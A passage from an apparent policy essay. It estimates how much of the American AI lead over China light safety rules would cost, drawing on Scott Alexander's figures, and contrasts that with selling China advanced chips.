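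Estimates of the lead range from five to nine months, so a government might reasonably refuse to give up more than two or three. But it would then have to state that limit, and a six-week delay would fall within it. Qian is right that someone who would support a slowdown only with a larger lead, but cannot say how large, isn't really setting a condition.

Many safety rules would shorten the American lead by less than six weeks. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), examines bills that would require companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. The tests would cost about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion expected for training a future model. People at AI laboratories suggested 1% instead, to cover staff, complexity and delays. Alexander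 added another 1% for outside audits and devices that report where chips are. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, a loss of about three days if effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

Alexander's figure is a rough estimate of the cost of light rules, based on a conversation with people in the industry rather than a survey. It doesn't cover a 90-day wait or a halving of compute. The pauses of 2026 also caused delays, which a percentage of the training budget doesn't measure. Still, his estimate shows how widely the effects of safety measures can vary. Many people who argue about China treat all such measures as if they slowed American companies by months.

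He compares these rules with a proposal to sell China more advanced chips, which by his figures would reduce the American advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by seven and a half months, slightly more than the average lead since 2023.
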